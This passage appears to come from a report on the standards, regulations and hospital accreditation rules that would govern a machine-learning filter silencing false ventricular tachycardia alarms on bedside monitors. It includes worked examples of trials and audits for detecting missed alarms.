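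This matters for deferral, which Syed and Yasaei distinguish from an alert. Some deferred alarms are true, and the review protects those patients. In a real monitor, deferred alarms would probably count as alarm conditions and need a priority and a signal.

### Priority by severity and speed

The manufacturer has to give each alarm condition a priority, based on how badly the patient could be harmed if nobody responds and how soon that harm could occur. The table follows the standard's 2012 amendment.

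| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Discomfort or minor reversible injury | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

The annex, as reproduced in Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, describes an immediate problem as one likely to injure or kill within seconds to several minutes. It lists asystole and ventricular fibrillation as immediate, and most other rhythm problems as prompt or delayed. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) that could kill within minutes is high priority whether it is classed as immediate or prompt. Most true VT alarms in San Francisco were for runs that stopped by themselves, but the priority depends on the potential harm.

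According to the annex, manufacturers should also consider how accurate an alarm is, and should generally choose the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows. The VT filter could therefore lower the priority of a doubtful alarm instead of withholding it. Under IEC's 2020 amendment, a high-priority alarm tells staff to interrupt their work, a medium-priority alarm to rearrange it, and a low-priority alarm to plan for later. A medium-priority signal would be too weak for a patient in lethal VT, but it would still alert the nurse.

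The same amendment defines a "clinically actionable" alarm as one that a panel of experts would agree requires staff to act within the time its priority implies. Examining the patient or correcting an unsuitable alarm limit counts as action. This definition is broader than the labelling rules in Berlin and Rotterdam, which relied mainly on recorded treatments. Many short VT runs could qualify, because somebody should look at the patient even if no treatment follows. A developer who counts only treatments will therefore underestimate how many actionable alarms the filter silences.

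### The ten-second limit

The standard divides an alarm's delay into two parts. The first runs from the event in the patient until the monitor determines that an alarm condition exists, and the second runs from then until the alarm signal. Har-El's *B.3 Accompanying documents, Instructions for use* lists what the manufacturer must disclose, including the mean of each part, the mean total delay and statistics on how much these delays vary.

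The variation matters for a filter that waits only when its prediction is uncertain. If it decides 90% of alarms immediately and waits 30 seconds for the rest, its mean extra delay is only three seconds, and a hospital that saw only the mean would not know that one alarm in ten came 30 seconds late.

IEC 60601-1-8 requires disclosure of alarm delays but sets no maximum. The standards for heart monitors, originally ANSI/AAMI EC13 in the United States and now IEC 60601-2-27, require the monitor to raise an alarm within ten seconds of the heart stopping or its rate crossing an alarm limit.

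Detection uses up part of that time. If a monitor waits five or six seconds without a heartbeat before it signals asystole, the filter has four or five seconds left. It can use any amount of earlier data, but it can't wait another 30 seconds, as programs did in the second event of the 2015 competition.

The ten-second limit covers cardiac standstill and high and low heart rates. For VT, the manufacturer instead reports how long the monitor takes to sound an alarm on standard test waveforms. VT at 160 beats a minute would also cross a high-rate threshold of 130, so the heart-rate alarm should still sound within ten seconds, even if the filter is delaying or has silenced the VT alarm. This backup fails if the VT is only 110 beats a minute, or if the filter also handles heart-rate alarms.

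The limit also does little to control missed alarms. A monitor that sounds every asystole alarm after 11 seconds fails, but one whose filter silences 2% of true asystole alarms can pass. This is because testers use simulated heartbeats, while filters make most of their mistakes on noisy recordings from patients.

### What staff can turn off

The 2012 amendment to IEC 60601-1-8 requires that staff have a way to stop an alarm's sound, or both its sound and its visual signal, although many safety experts wanted critical alarms that nobody could turn off after the death in Boston. The manufacturer can offer a timed pause, an indefinite off state or both, so a monitor that allows only a pause complies.

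Several rules make it easier to notice that an alarm is off:

- The monitor must show a symbol for the paused or off state.
- Staff must be able to find out which alarms it affects.
- If they turn off only the sound, the visual signal meant for someone a metre away has to remain.
- Turning off one alarm must leave the others working.

These rules might not have helped in Boston, where nobody understood the message that the alarms were off.

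The standard's rules on silencing cover alarms that staff turn off, and don't clearly cover a filter that silences one alarm at a time. A nurse who walks up to the bed can therefore see that a colleague has paused the ventricular tachycardia alarm, but may see no sign that the software has just withheld one.

### What the log has to contain

Clause 6.12 makes an alarm log optional. If a monitor has one for staff, the log must record every high- and medium-priority alarm condition and its time. The amendment recommends also storing the data that caused the alarm, where feasible. Experts would need the waveforms from that data to judge whether a silenced VT alarm was true.

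A second kind of log is for the hospital to use after the patient has left. It must also record each change to the alarm settings, and nobody may edit or delete its entries. Such a log could have shown when somebody turned off the crisis alarms at Massachusetts General, though the clause does not require it to record who did it. Like the Texas log, it may discard old data when full if the instructions explain this.

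If the VT filter rejects an event before the monitor declares an alarm condition, the standard does not require the log to include it. A hospital could then have a log that is complete by the standard's definition but contains none of the silenced alarms. A hospital that wants to review them should ask for a log of every rejected event when it buys the monitor.

### Alarms sent over a network

The 2020 amendment distinguishes two kinds of network for alarms. In a distributed alarm system, each part confirms that the next one has received the alarm, and the system must raise a technical alarm if delivery fails. The other kind passes on information without guaranteeing delivery. Devices that cannot meet the requirements for a distributed alarm system, such as one-way pagers, must carry a warning that staff should not rely on them for alarms.

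If a hospital placed the VT filter between its monitors and its nurses' handhelds, the first kind of network would reveal a broken connection or a crashed filter. Under the amendment, being unable to send an alarm counts as a failure. If these rules had applied to iRhythm's patch, which stopped transmitting at a fixed limit, it would arguably have had to raise a technical alarm. But the network can't detect a wrong decision, because every message still arrives correctly when the filter labels a true VT alarm false.

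Some networks also let the nurse reply. IEC (2014), a technical report on such systems, describes a case in which a monitor detects low oxygen, the first nurse declines the alarm, and the system sends it to a second nurse, who accepts it and adjusts the patient's oxygen. If a problem continues for too long, the system should raise the alarm's priority or notify more people. The 2020 amendment defines a state for alarms that nobody has accepted or declined in time.

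These functions could make deferral safer. The filter could send an unclear VT alarm to a reviewer, and the monitor could sound it at the bedside if nobody accepted it within, say, 20 seconds.

### When the software cannot classify an alarm

The standard also includes an algorithm's inability to classify the available data among its examples of technical alarm conditions, so software can raise a technical alarm instead of guessing. If both ECG leads were noisy and the pulse signal was missing, the VT filter could alert the nurse that it could not assess the rhythm and that the sensors needed attention.

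That message is more useful than silence or an ordinary VT alarm, because reattaching the finger sensor could let the filter assess the next alarm. But it also sounds like routine maintenance, and a nurse who has learned that "check sensors" usually means a loose electrode may respond slowly when the patient is in VT. The manufacturer should therefore base the message's priority on the possibility of VT.

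Alarms that a filter cannot classify can also distort its published results. Suppose 100 true VT alarms reach the filter, which silences 2, sounds 88 and cannot classify 10. The manufacturer could truthfully report that the filter silenced 2 of the 90 true alarms it classified, or 2.2%. But if nurses respond too late to five of the other ten, seven of the 100 true alarms get no timely response, including the two the filter silenced. The report should state how many true alarms the filter could not classify and what signal staff received for them.

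### No maximum missed-alarm rate

The standard's requirements set no maximum missed-alarm rate. Its opening clause does not specify what should trigger an alarm condition or whether a device needs alarms. Clause 6.2 requires a description of the alarm logic, and the list of items for the instructions includes delays, priorities and sound levels but no error rates. Johner Institute also reads the standard as setting no specific requirements for alarm accuracy and leaving this to the manufacturer's risk analysis.

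The annex, as quoted in Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, describes both missed and false alarms as potentially hazardous. It recommends that algorithms provide "on balance, an overall benefit" to patient care and aim for nearly 100% sensitivity and specificity. This target doesn't help in choosing the VT filter's threshold, because raising the threshold to silence more false alarms also silences more true ones.

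Another principle in the annex offers a clearer test, but a weak one. With the alarm system, staff should be more likely to detect and respond to a problem than they would be without alarm signals. Suppose they would notice 40% of VT episodes without any alarms, and would miss 3% of the true alarms that sounded. (Both figures are invented.) The system passes if

(1 − s) × 0.97 > 0.40

where s is the missed-alarm rate. A filter could silence up to 58% of true alarms and still pass. If the comparison is with an unfiltered monitor whose true alarms staff miss 5% of the time, the limit is about 2%, as in the earlier calculation. The "overall benefit" test makes sense for a filter only if the comparison is with the monitor as it was before.

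The 2020 amendment's definition of a nuisance alarm is the closest the standard comes to weighing missed alarms against false ones. An alarm signal is a nuisance if experts would agree that it does more harm than the resulting action does good. The earlier threshold of 1/(1 + R) uses the same comparison, but the amendment gives no value for R, which is how many times worse a missed alarm is than a false one.

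### What risk management adds

The missing numbers are supposed to come from risk management under ISO 14971, the general standard for medical device risks, which defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and compares the remaining risks with criteria it has set itself. If a remaining risk exceeds those criteria and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may still argue that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. The manufacturer also has to collect information after the device goes on sale.

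Clause 4 of the alarm standard requires the manufacturer's risk file to cover hazards that arise from the alarm system itself, so the file for the VT filter has to cover true alarms that the filter silences. In the San Francisco data, 77 beds had 12 life-threatening VT alarms in a month. If the filter silenced 2.2% of them, it would silence roughly one every four months. At 5.6%, the upper end of the uncertainty in that run, it would silence roughly one every six or seven weeks.

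Suppose each of these errors lowers the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, again an invented figure. At a missed-alarm rate of 2.2%, the filter would cause about one death every three years in these units. A hospital would probably never notice, but if the manufacturer sold the filter to 100 similar hospitals, it would cause about 30 deaths a year. The estimate is probably too high if long episodes are easier to recognise than short ones, or if another alarm usually brings help.

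The filter would remove about 2,500 false VT alarms a month, which is a little more than one of the 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day. A filter for VT alone would therefore hardly make the ward quieter. But it would raise the share of VT alarms that are true from about 5% to 16%, excluding the patient with the implanted device, and nurses might respond faster to VT alarms as a result.

AAMI 34971, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation and the British Standards Institution, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It covers problems such as biased training data, models that fit their training data too closely, systems that change during use and users who trust the software too much. For the VT filter, a manufacturer would need to ask whether data from three hospitals represent its customers' patients, and whether nurses will take silence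 as proof that a patient is well. The guidance sets no numerical limits for errors. ISO has been developing an international counterpart, ISO/TS 24971-2.

A manufacturer could make a low missed-alarm rate part of the filter's "essential performance". *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards and the 4th Edition of IEC 60601‑1*, from In Compliance Magazine, describes this as clinical performance whose loss, or decline beyond the manufacturer's stated limits, creates an unacceptable risk. The file would then include a numerical limit on missed alarms, but the manufacturer would still choose that limit.

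### Should the standard set a number?

The case for leaving the decision to risk management is that the right limit depends on details a general standard can't cover. Missing an asystole alarm is much worse than missing an alarm for a six-beat run of VT. A filter that removes only the sound is safer than one that also removes the message, and a monitor with a good backup alarm can tolerate more errors than one without.

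A fixed limit on the missed-alarm rate could also encourage poor design. The rate counts only true alarms that the monitor raised, so a manufacturer could lower it by making the monitor less sensitive to difficult cases. Those patients would then get no alarm, and the rate would not include them. To prevent this, a limit would have to cover the monitor and filter together.

A numerical limit also means little without a specified test. The 2015 competition's winning program silenced 6% of true VT alarms in one collection and 14% in another. If a standard required less than 10%, the program would pass or fail depending on which collection the tester used.

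Risk management depends on feedback that a silencing filter removes, so a manufacturer may receive no complaints about a dangerous filter. The manufacturer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and sells the product partly on how quiet it makes the ward. Nobody has measured how much better staff respond after filtering, so the benefit the manufacturer claims is largely an assumption.

Har-El, commenting on how intelligent alarm systems assign priorities, argues that the standard should state the manufacturer's duty in terms of risk statistics. The ten-second limit shows that standards committees can agree on a number when they consider a danger serious enough, even though a ten-second delay does not harm every patient equally.

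A good first step would be common reporting rules that require manufacturers to publish the missed-alarm rate for each alarm type, its upper confidence limit, and the number of true alarms and patients in the test. The annex already recommends that they test algorithms on standard databases and report both kinds of error in a common format, so the committee would mainly have to make that recommendation a requirement. It would also need to keep some recordings hidden from developers, who can tune a program to public ones.

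A numerical limit is justified now for asystole and ventricular fibrillation, because these alarms need an immediate response and pulse checks already work well for asystole. Testing a 1% limit would require at least 299 independent true alarms. The San Francisco units recorded 260 true asystole alarms in one month, but many probably came from the same patients, so several hospitals would have to pool their recordings. Ventricular fibrillation is rarer, so collecting enough alarms would take longer. For VT, any limit strict enough to reassure clinicians would probably rule out current filters, and the committee would need better evidence of how much harm false VT alarms do before setting one.

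A numerical limit would fit best in the heart-monitor standard, since the general standard covers devices as different as ventilators and infusion pumps. Where the two conflict, the device-specific standard takes priority. The IEC already has guidance for committees that write alarm rules for particular devices (IEC, 2017). A limit in the heart-monitor standard could have wide effects, because regulators recognise about a third of the responsible committee's standards as relevant to market entry (IEC, 2026).

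## Regulators and hospital accreditors: what must be shown before and after an algorithm goes into use

None of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or England sets a maximum missed-alarm rate for software that silences alarms. The rules differ in what evidence they require before the software goes on sale and in who must look for its mistakes afterwards.

If a manufacturer builds Syed and Yasaei's VT model into a bedside monitor, as in the earlier example, it deals with the regulators first. The hospital that buys the monitor then has duties of its own.

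### The US rules for rhythm alarms

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Arrhythmia detector and alarm (including ST–segment measurement and alarm)*, a device that monitors the ECG and gives a visible or audible signal when an arrhythmia occurs belongs to class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. Before selling such a device, a manufacturer normally has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.

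The manufacturer must also address the risks listed in FDA's *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* (2003), either by following its recommendations or by some equally safe method. These risks include misclassified arrhythmias, delayed response to life-threatening ones, and loss of an alarm at the bedside or central station, all of which a VT filter could cause.

The document recommends testing the software on at least two collections of recordings, with at least three cardiologists labelling the rhythms. The manufacturer should not test on the collection it used for development. Syed and Yasaei's published results would not meet these recommendations, because they trained and tested on separate parts of one collection, VTaC, where usually only two experts labelled each alarm.

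The recordings should generally come from real patients. FDA accepts simulated recordings if an arrhythmia is too rare to obtain real ones and the manufacturer documents this. Simulated recordings could supplement the few true alarms for ventricular fibrillation, but a clean simulated rhythm would not show how well a filter handles noise.

The label should cover only the arrhythmias that the manufacturer tested. For example, a filter tested only on VT alarms should not be labeled for use on asystole alarms.

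The manufacturer reports sensitivity and specificity, but the document gives no minimum for either. In one type of application, the manufacturer can describe the pass mark it intends to use and run the test later, provided the device passes before it goes on sale. FDA reviewers can question a pass mark they consider too low, which gives them some control over missed alarms. Buyers may never learn the pass mark, as with Medtronic's filter for implanted monitors.

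### What a filter is equivalent to

If the predicate is an ordinary monitor, the manufacturer has to explain why any differences do not make the new device less safe or effective. Filtering lowers the monitor's sensitivity, so the manufacturer would have to rely on the benefit of a quieter ward, which has not yet been measured.

The next manufacturer would have an easier task because it could name the first filter as its predicate. Suppose five filters followed in turn, each keeping 99% as many true alarms as the one before, and reviewers considered each difference too small to matter. The fifth would keep only about 95% as many true alarms as the original monitor. Comparing every filter with an unfiltered monitor would prevent this.

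The FDA does not usually ask for clinical studies of rhythm alarms, but it may for new technology or significantly new algorithm techniques. A learned model that silences alarms seems a clear case for asking for them, since bench tests on stored recordings can't show how nurses will respond to a quieter ward.

It is unclear whether the FDA has cleared any learned model to silence a primary bedside alarm, the one staff are supposed to rely on. Medtronic's filter withholds alerts that a clinic would otherwise review later. Secondary notification software, which sends copies of alarms to nurses' phones, can filter those copies while the bedside monitor still sounds.

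A hospital can look up a product's clearance and check whether its intended use covers primary alarms. FDA files rhythm alarms under the product code DSI and bedside monitors that include them under MHX. Even a thorough search might miss a filter if the manufacturer built it into an arrhythmia detector and described the whole product as a detector.

### Why decision-support rules offer no way out

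In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final, non-binding guidance on where the boundary lies. The software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
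3. It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
4. The professional can review the basis for its recommendations independently.

The VT filter fails the first criterion because it analyses ECG waveforms. FDA (2026) gives the example of software that checks a waveform from an already cleared device for arrhythmias. So a company that sells only the filter, for use with another company's monitor, is still selling a medical device.

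Software can be a device even if it doesn't read waveforms. FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, so software that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate values from the patient's record and alerts staff to deterioration is also a device. FDA would probably treat methods like SuperAlarm, which looks for dangerous combinations of ordinary alarms, the same way.

The filter also fails the fourth criterion, because a nurse can't review the basis of a decision about a possible cardiac arrest in the few seconds available. FDA's discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on software, includes errors of omission, or "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". A nurse who stays away because the filter silenced a true alarm would be making this kind of error, with no way of knowing it. The guidance gives examples of software that detects, recommends or alerts,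 but none of software that silences.

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as cutting unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that it was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. According to the National Law Review, FDA removed most of the language that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion, but left it in at least one place. FDA issued a corrected version on 29 January. Time-critical software still fails the fourth criterion. The revision hardly matters for the VT filter, because Congress wrote the first criterion into the statute.

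### Subgroups and planned updates

The 2003 document has no section on how performance varies between patient groups. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and races. A VT filter's performance is most likely to differ for patients without a pulse signal and those whose ordinary heartbeats have wide QRS complexes.

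Testing each subgroup separately requires many more true alarms. Showing a missed-alarm rate below 1% in each of four groups would take at least 1,196 true alarms (299 per group), which is most of the 1,441 in VTaC, and the developer also needs those for training.

For software to meet the fourth criterion for exemption from regulation, FDA recommends that developers describe their data, report their validation results and point out missing or corrupted inputs for the individual patient. A hospital buying a regulated filter should ask for at least as much information.

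FDA can also agree to future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, their risks and how it will test them. If FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Medtronic has such a plan for its filter. A good plan for the VT filter would set a maximum missed-alarm rate and require each update to be tested on new alarms.

The new alarms matter because repeated attempts make a model more likely to pass by chance. A model that silences 1% of true alarms has about a 5% chance of silencing none in a test of 299. If a manufacturer tests ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

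After a device is sold, US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, and hospitals must report such deaths. These duties begin only when somebody suspects the device. If a patient in ventricular tachycardia dies and nobody checks which alarms the filter withheld, the record may show only that a very ill patient had a cardiac arrest.

### Europe: one law now, another from August 2028

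The EU's medical device regulation already applies to the alarm filter. Software that monitors vital signs falls into class IIb, the second-highest risk class, if a change in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. The manufacturer also needs a clinical evaluation and a plan for collecting data after release.

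The regulation requires patient monitors to have alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. It sets no limit on the share of those situations that an alarm may miss. The manufacturer proposes a limit in its risk file, and the notified body can challenge it.

The AI Act will add a second set of duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that AI-enabled medical devices belong in the Act's high-risk category, settling a long-running question. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) confirms that manufacturers will have to meet both laws in parallel.

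Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment that followed came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. For most medical devices the delay is one year, because the previous deadline was 2 August 2027, as DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* states, although MedTech Europe gives it as August 2026.

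Once these duties apply, the manufacturer will have to state the filter's accuracy in its instructions, which the alarm standard does not require. Its choice of measure matters. In San Francisco, 88.8% of the annotated rhythm alarms were false, so a program that silenced all of them would have been 88.8% accurate while missing every true alarm. Hospitals therefore need the missed-alarm rate for each type of alarm.

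The Act also requires automatic logs, which the hospital must keep for at least six months. The Texas central station began overwriting its entries after 90 days, half that time. But the duties generally do not cover products already on the market until their design changes significantly, so a filter launched before August 2028 could remain exempt for years.

### England: a hazard log and a named clinician

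England's National Health Service has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both apply alongside the UK's medical device regulations.

Each organisation has to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. It also keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how it could harm patients and what the organisation is doing about it. A safety case then sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

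For the VT filter, an entry might read as follows:

- **Hazard:** the filter silences a true VT alarm.
- **Possible cause:** both ECG leads are noisy and the finger sensor has come off.
- **Harm:** staff start treatment late.
- **Control:** the filter sounds every alarm that arrives without a usable pulse signal.
- **Evidence:** tests with the sensor disconnected, and a monthly review of silenced alarms.

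The manufacturer and the hospital may reasonably rate this hazard differently. A hospital's safety officer might call one silenced life-threatening alarm every four months rare, but a manufacturer with 100 such customers would expect about 300 silenced a year.

These standards don't set a number for acceptable risk either, because each organisation sets its own criteria. Their advantage is that a named clinician has to consider what risk is acceptable at the hospital, where the alarm load and patients may differ from those in the manufacturer's data.

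### The Joint Commission's alarm goal

US hospitals have separate duties through accreditation. In 2025, the alarm goal in the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2024) required leaders to make alarm safety a priority and hospitals to identify their most important alarms and write policies for managing them.

The Joint Commission rewrote its goals for January 2026. According to its own comparison, the rewrite deletes the duty on leaders and keeps the other two duties almost word for word. Alarm safety no longer has its own goal and now falls under a broader one about giving the correct patient the correct care at the correct time. The Joint Commission (2025) explains that the new chapter collects requirements that go beyond federal regulation. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) notes that the chapter introduces no new requirements.

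Removing the duty on leaders probably changes little, because a hospital could have met it with a sentence in its annual plan. The alarm policies required by the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) matter more. They must cover when staff can disable an alarm signal, who may change alarm settings or switch them off, and how the hospital checks that alarms work and that staff can detect them.

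These rules are suited to alarms that people turn off. A VT filter in San Francisco would withhold about 2,500 alarms a month without anyone touching a monitor. The goal does not mention such software, but a hospital could apply the policies to it by treating the filter's threshold as an alarm setting. A named person would then have to approve any change to the threshold, including one made by a manufacturer's software update. The regular checks could include test recordings of VT.

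The goal sets no limit on missed alarms, so a hospital could meet the goal with a careful written policy for a filter whose error rate is unknown.

### Voluntary guidance on AI

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which comes closer to what a filter needs. The guidance covers many uses of AI, including patient monitoring. It advises hospitals to ask how the vendor tested a product and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. According to the summary in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), hospitals should also request the vendor's data on bias and test on local data.

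After installation, the hospital should check the tool's performance regularly, and more often if the tool drives clinical decisions. The Joint Commission and CHAI also want vendors to tell hospitals about model changes that might require an extra check. Hospitals should record AI-related harm and near misses as patient safety events and share them, without identifying details, with an independent organisation.

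All of this is voluntary, and as with any reporting system, somebody has to notice an event before it can be reported. A patient's lawyer might still present the guidance in court as a description of what a careful hospital would have done.

The Joint Commission then launched a certification programme in June 2026 (Hooper Lundy, *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care*, 2026). The programme assesses how a hospital governs and monitors its AI. It does not certify individual products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so a hospital's certificate does not show how many true alarms a particular filter silences.

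National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, wants nurses to be able to override an AI system when their professional judgement differs from the system's output. The AI Act will also require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard or reverse its output.

The right to override a silencing filter is worth little unless the nurse knows which alarms it has silenced. The bedside monitor could display a list of silenced alarms and have a button that turns the filter off for that patient, so that a worried nurse could hear every alarm. A mistaken override would only add some noise.

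### How the regimes compare

| Rules | Who decides the acceptable missed-alarm rate | Evidence before use | Who watches afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews | Equivalence to an existing device; tests on labelled recordings; clinical data if FDA asks | Manufacturer; hospitals report deaths |
| EU device regulation | Manufacturer, checked by a notified body | Clinical evaluation and risk file | Manufacturer and national authorities |
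| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Manufacturer, within the same assessment | Stated accuracy; records of data and risks | Manufacturer; hospital monitors use and keeps logs |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160, England | Manufacturer and hospital, each for itself | Hazard log and safety case from each | Both, with named safety officers |
| Joint Commission alarm goal | Not addressed | Written alarm policies | Hospital |
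| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, voluntary | Hospital, in practice | Vendor's test results; validation on local data | Hospital, with voluntary reports |

None of these rules specifically requires a hospital to first run the filter without silencing any alarms, or to have experts review silenced alarms afterwards. The European and English rules require some evidence before use and some monitoring afterwards, and these two methods would be sensible ways to provide them. FDA could ask for a trial as clinical data. The voluntary US guidance comes closest to describing the two methods, since it recommends local validation and regular checks.

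### A trial in which every alarm still sounds

Researchers often call this a silent trial, a confusing name here because the ward stays as noisy as before. The filter receives live data and records what it would have done, but the monitors ignore it. A hospital could run one as follows:

1. Before starting, the team fixes the model and its threshold, and decides what result would end the project.
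2. For each alarm, the software records whether it would have silenced it and how long the decision took.
3. Experts who cannot see the software's decisions judge whether each alarm was true and whether it needed a response.
4. Observers or cameras record whether staff responded in time.

Such a trial finds problems that don't appear in stored recordings. On a ward, the filter has to handle unclear alarms like those VTaC leaves out. The trial would also show how often the waveforms arrive late or with a channel missing.

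Recording the staff's responses makes the trial much more informative. Suppose that it includes 1,000 alarms that needed a response, with these invented results:

| | Staff responded in time | Staff did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter would have silenced | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Filter would have let sound | 932 | 46 | 978 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the hospital switched the filter on, patients would lose the 18 timely responses in the top row. Silencing the four alarms beside them would do no further harm, because staff missed those anyway. The filter could improve responses only to the 46 alarms that would still sound and that staff now miss. To make up for the 18 lost responses, staff on the quieter ward would have to answer 18 of those 46, or 39%.

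That may or may not be realistic, but the comparison can rule a filter out. If the filter would have silenced 50 alarms that staff answered in time, and staff missed only 46 of the others, no improvement in their response could make up for the loss. The team could stop there without having put a patient at risk. Most hospitals would have fewer than 1,000 alarms, so their estimates would be less precise.

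The trial can't show how many of the 46 the staff would catch, because the filter doesn't silence any alarms during it. It also can't show how silencing affects the signal. When a loose electrode sets off a false alarm, the nurse who comes to the bed usually fixes the electrode. Once the filter silences those alarms, electrodes may stay loose for longer, and the filter would then have to classify the next alarm from a worse signal than any in the trial.

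Before silencing the alarms that the filter classifies as false, a cautious hospital could next lower their priority on a few wards at a time, in random order. Wards that had not yet made the change would provide the comparison that the Boston Medical Center pilot lacked.

### An audit of silenced alarms

Once the filter is live, experts can look for its mistakes in the waveforms from before and after each silenced alarm.

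Reviewing a small random sample of silenced alarms can easily miss the true ones. In San Francisco, if the patient with the implanted device is excluded, a filter with a missed-alarm rate of 2.2% would silence roughly four true VT alarms a month, along with about 2,500 false ones. Reviewers who checked a random 300 of the silenced alarms each month would find no true alarms in about two months out of three.

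Suppose the filter then became five times worse, perhaps after a change of monitor software. If the hospital investigated whenever reviewers found at least two true alarms in their 300, it would catch the problem in about 65% of months. It would also investigate in about 7% of months when the filter was performing as usual. This rate of detection is tolerable if the filter declines gradually, but slow if it declines suddenly.

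Reviewing all 2,500 would take about 42 hours at a minute each, which a large hospital could manage for the first month or two. Later it could concentrate on the alarms that the model found hardest. Reviewers might check all 200 silenced alarms closest to the threshold and a random tenth of the other 2,300, then estimate the total as

true alarms silenced = number found near the threshold + 10 × number found in the random tenth

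The random part has to stay because reviewers who looked only near the threshold would miss the model's confident errors. Each true alarm found in the random part raises the estimate by ten, so a hospital should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

Reviewers should also examine every alarm silenced in the hours before a cardiac arrest, an emergency call or an unexpected death. This covers the errors that matter most, but it can't give an error rate because it leaves out patients who recovered on their own.

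US hospitals already have a committee that could do this. The Joint Commission requires an interdisciplinary group to review resuscitation cases and suggest improvements. Examples of what to review include how quickly staff responded and how often early warning signs preceded arrests outside critical care. The requirement doesn't mention alarms withheld by software, but the committee could add them to each case review. In the San Francisco units, where 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest in the month, that would have meant checking the filter's log about four times a week.
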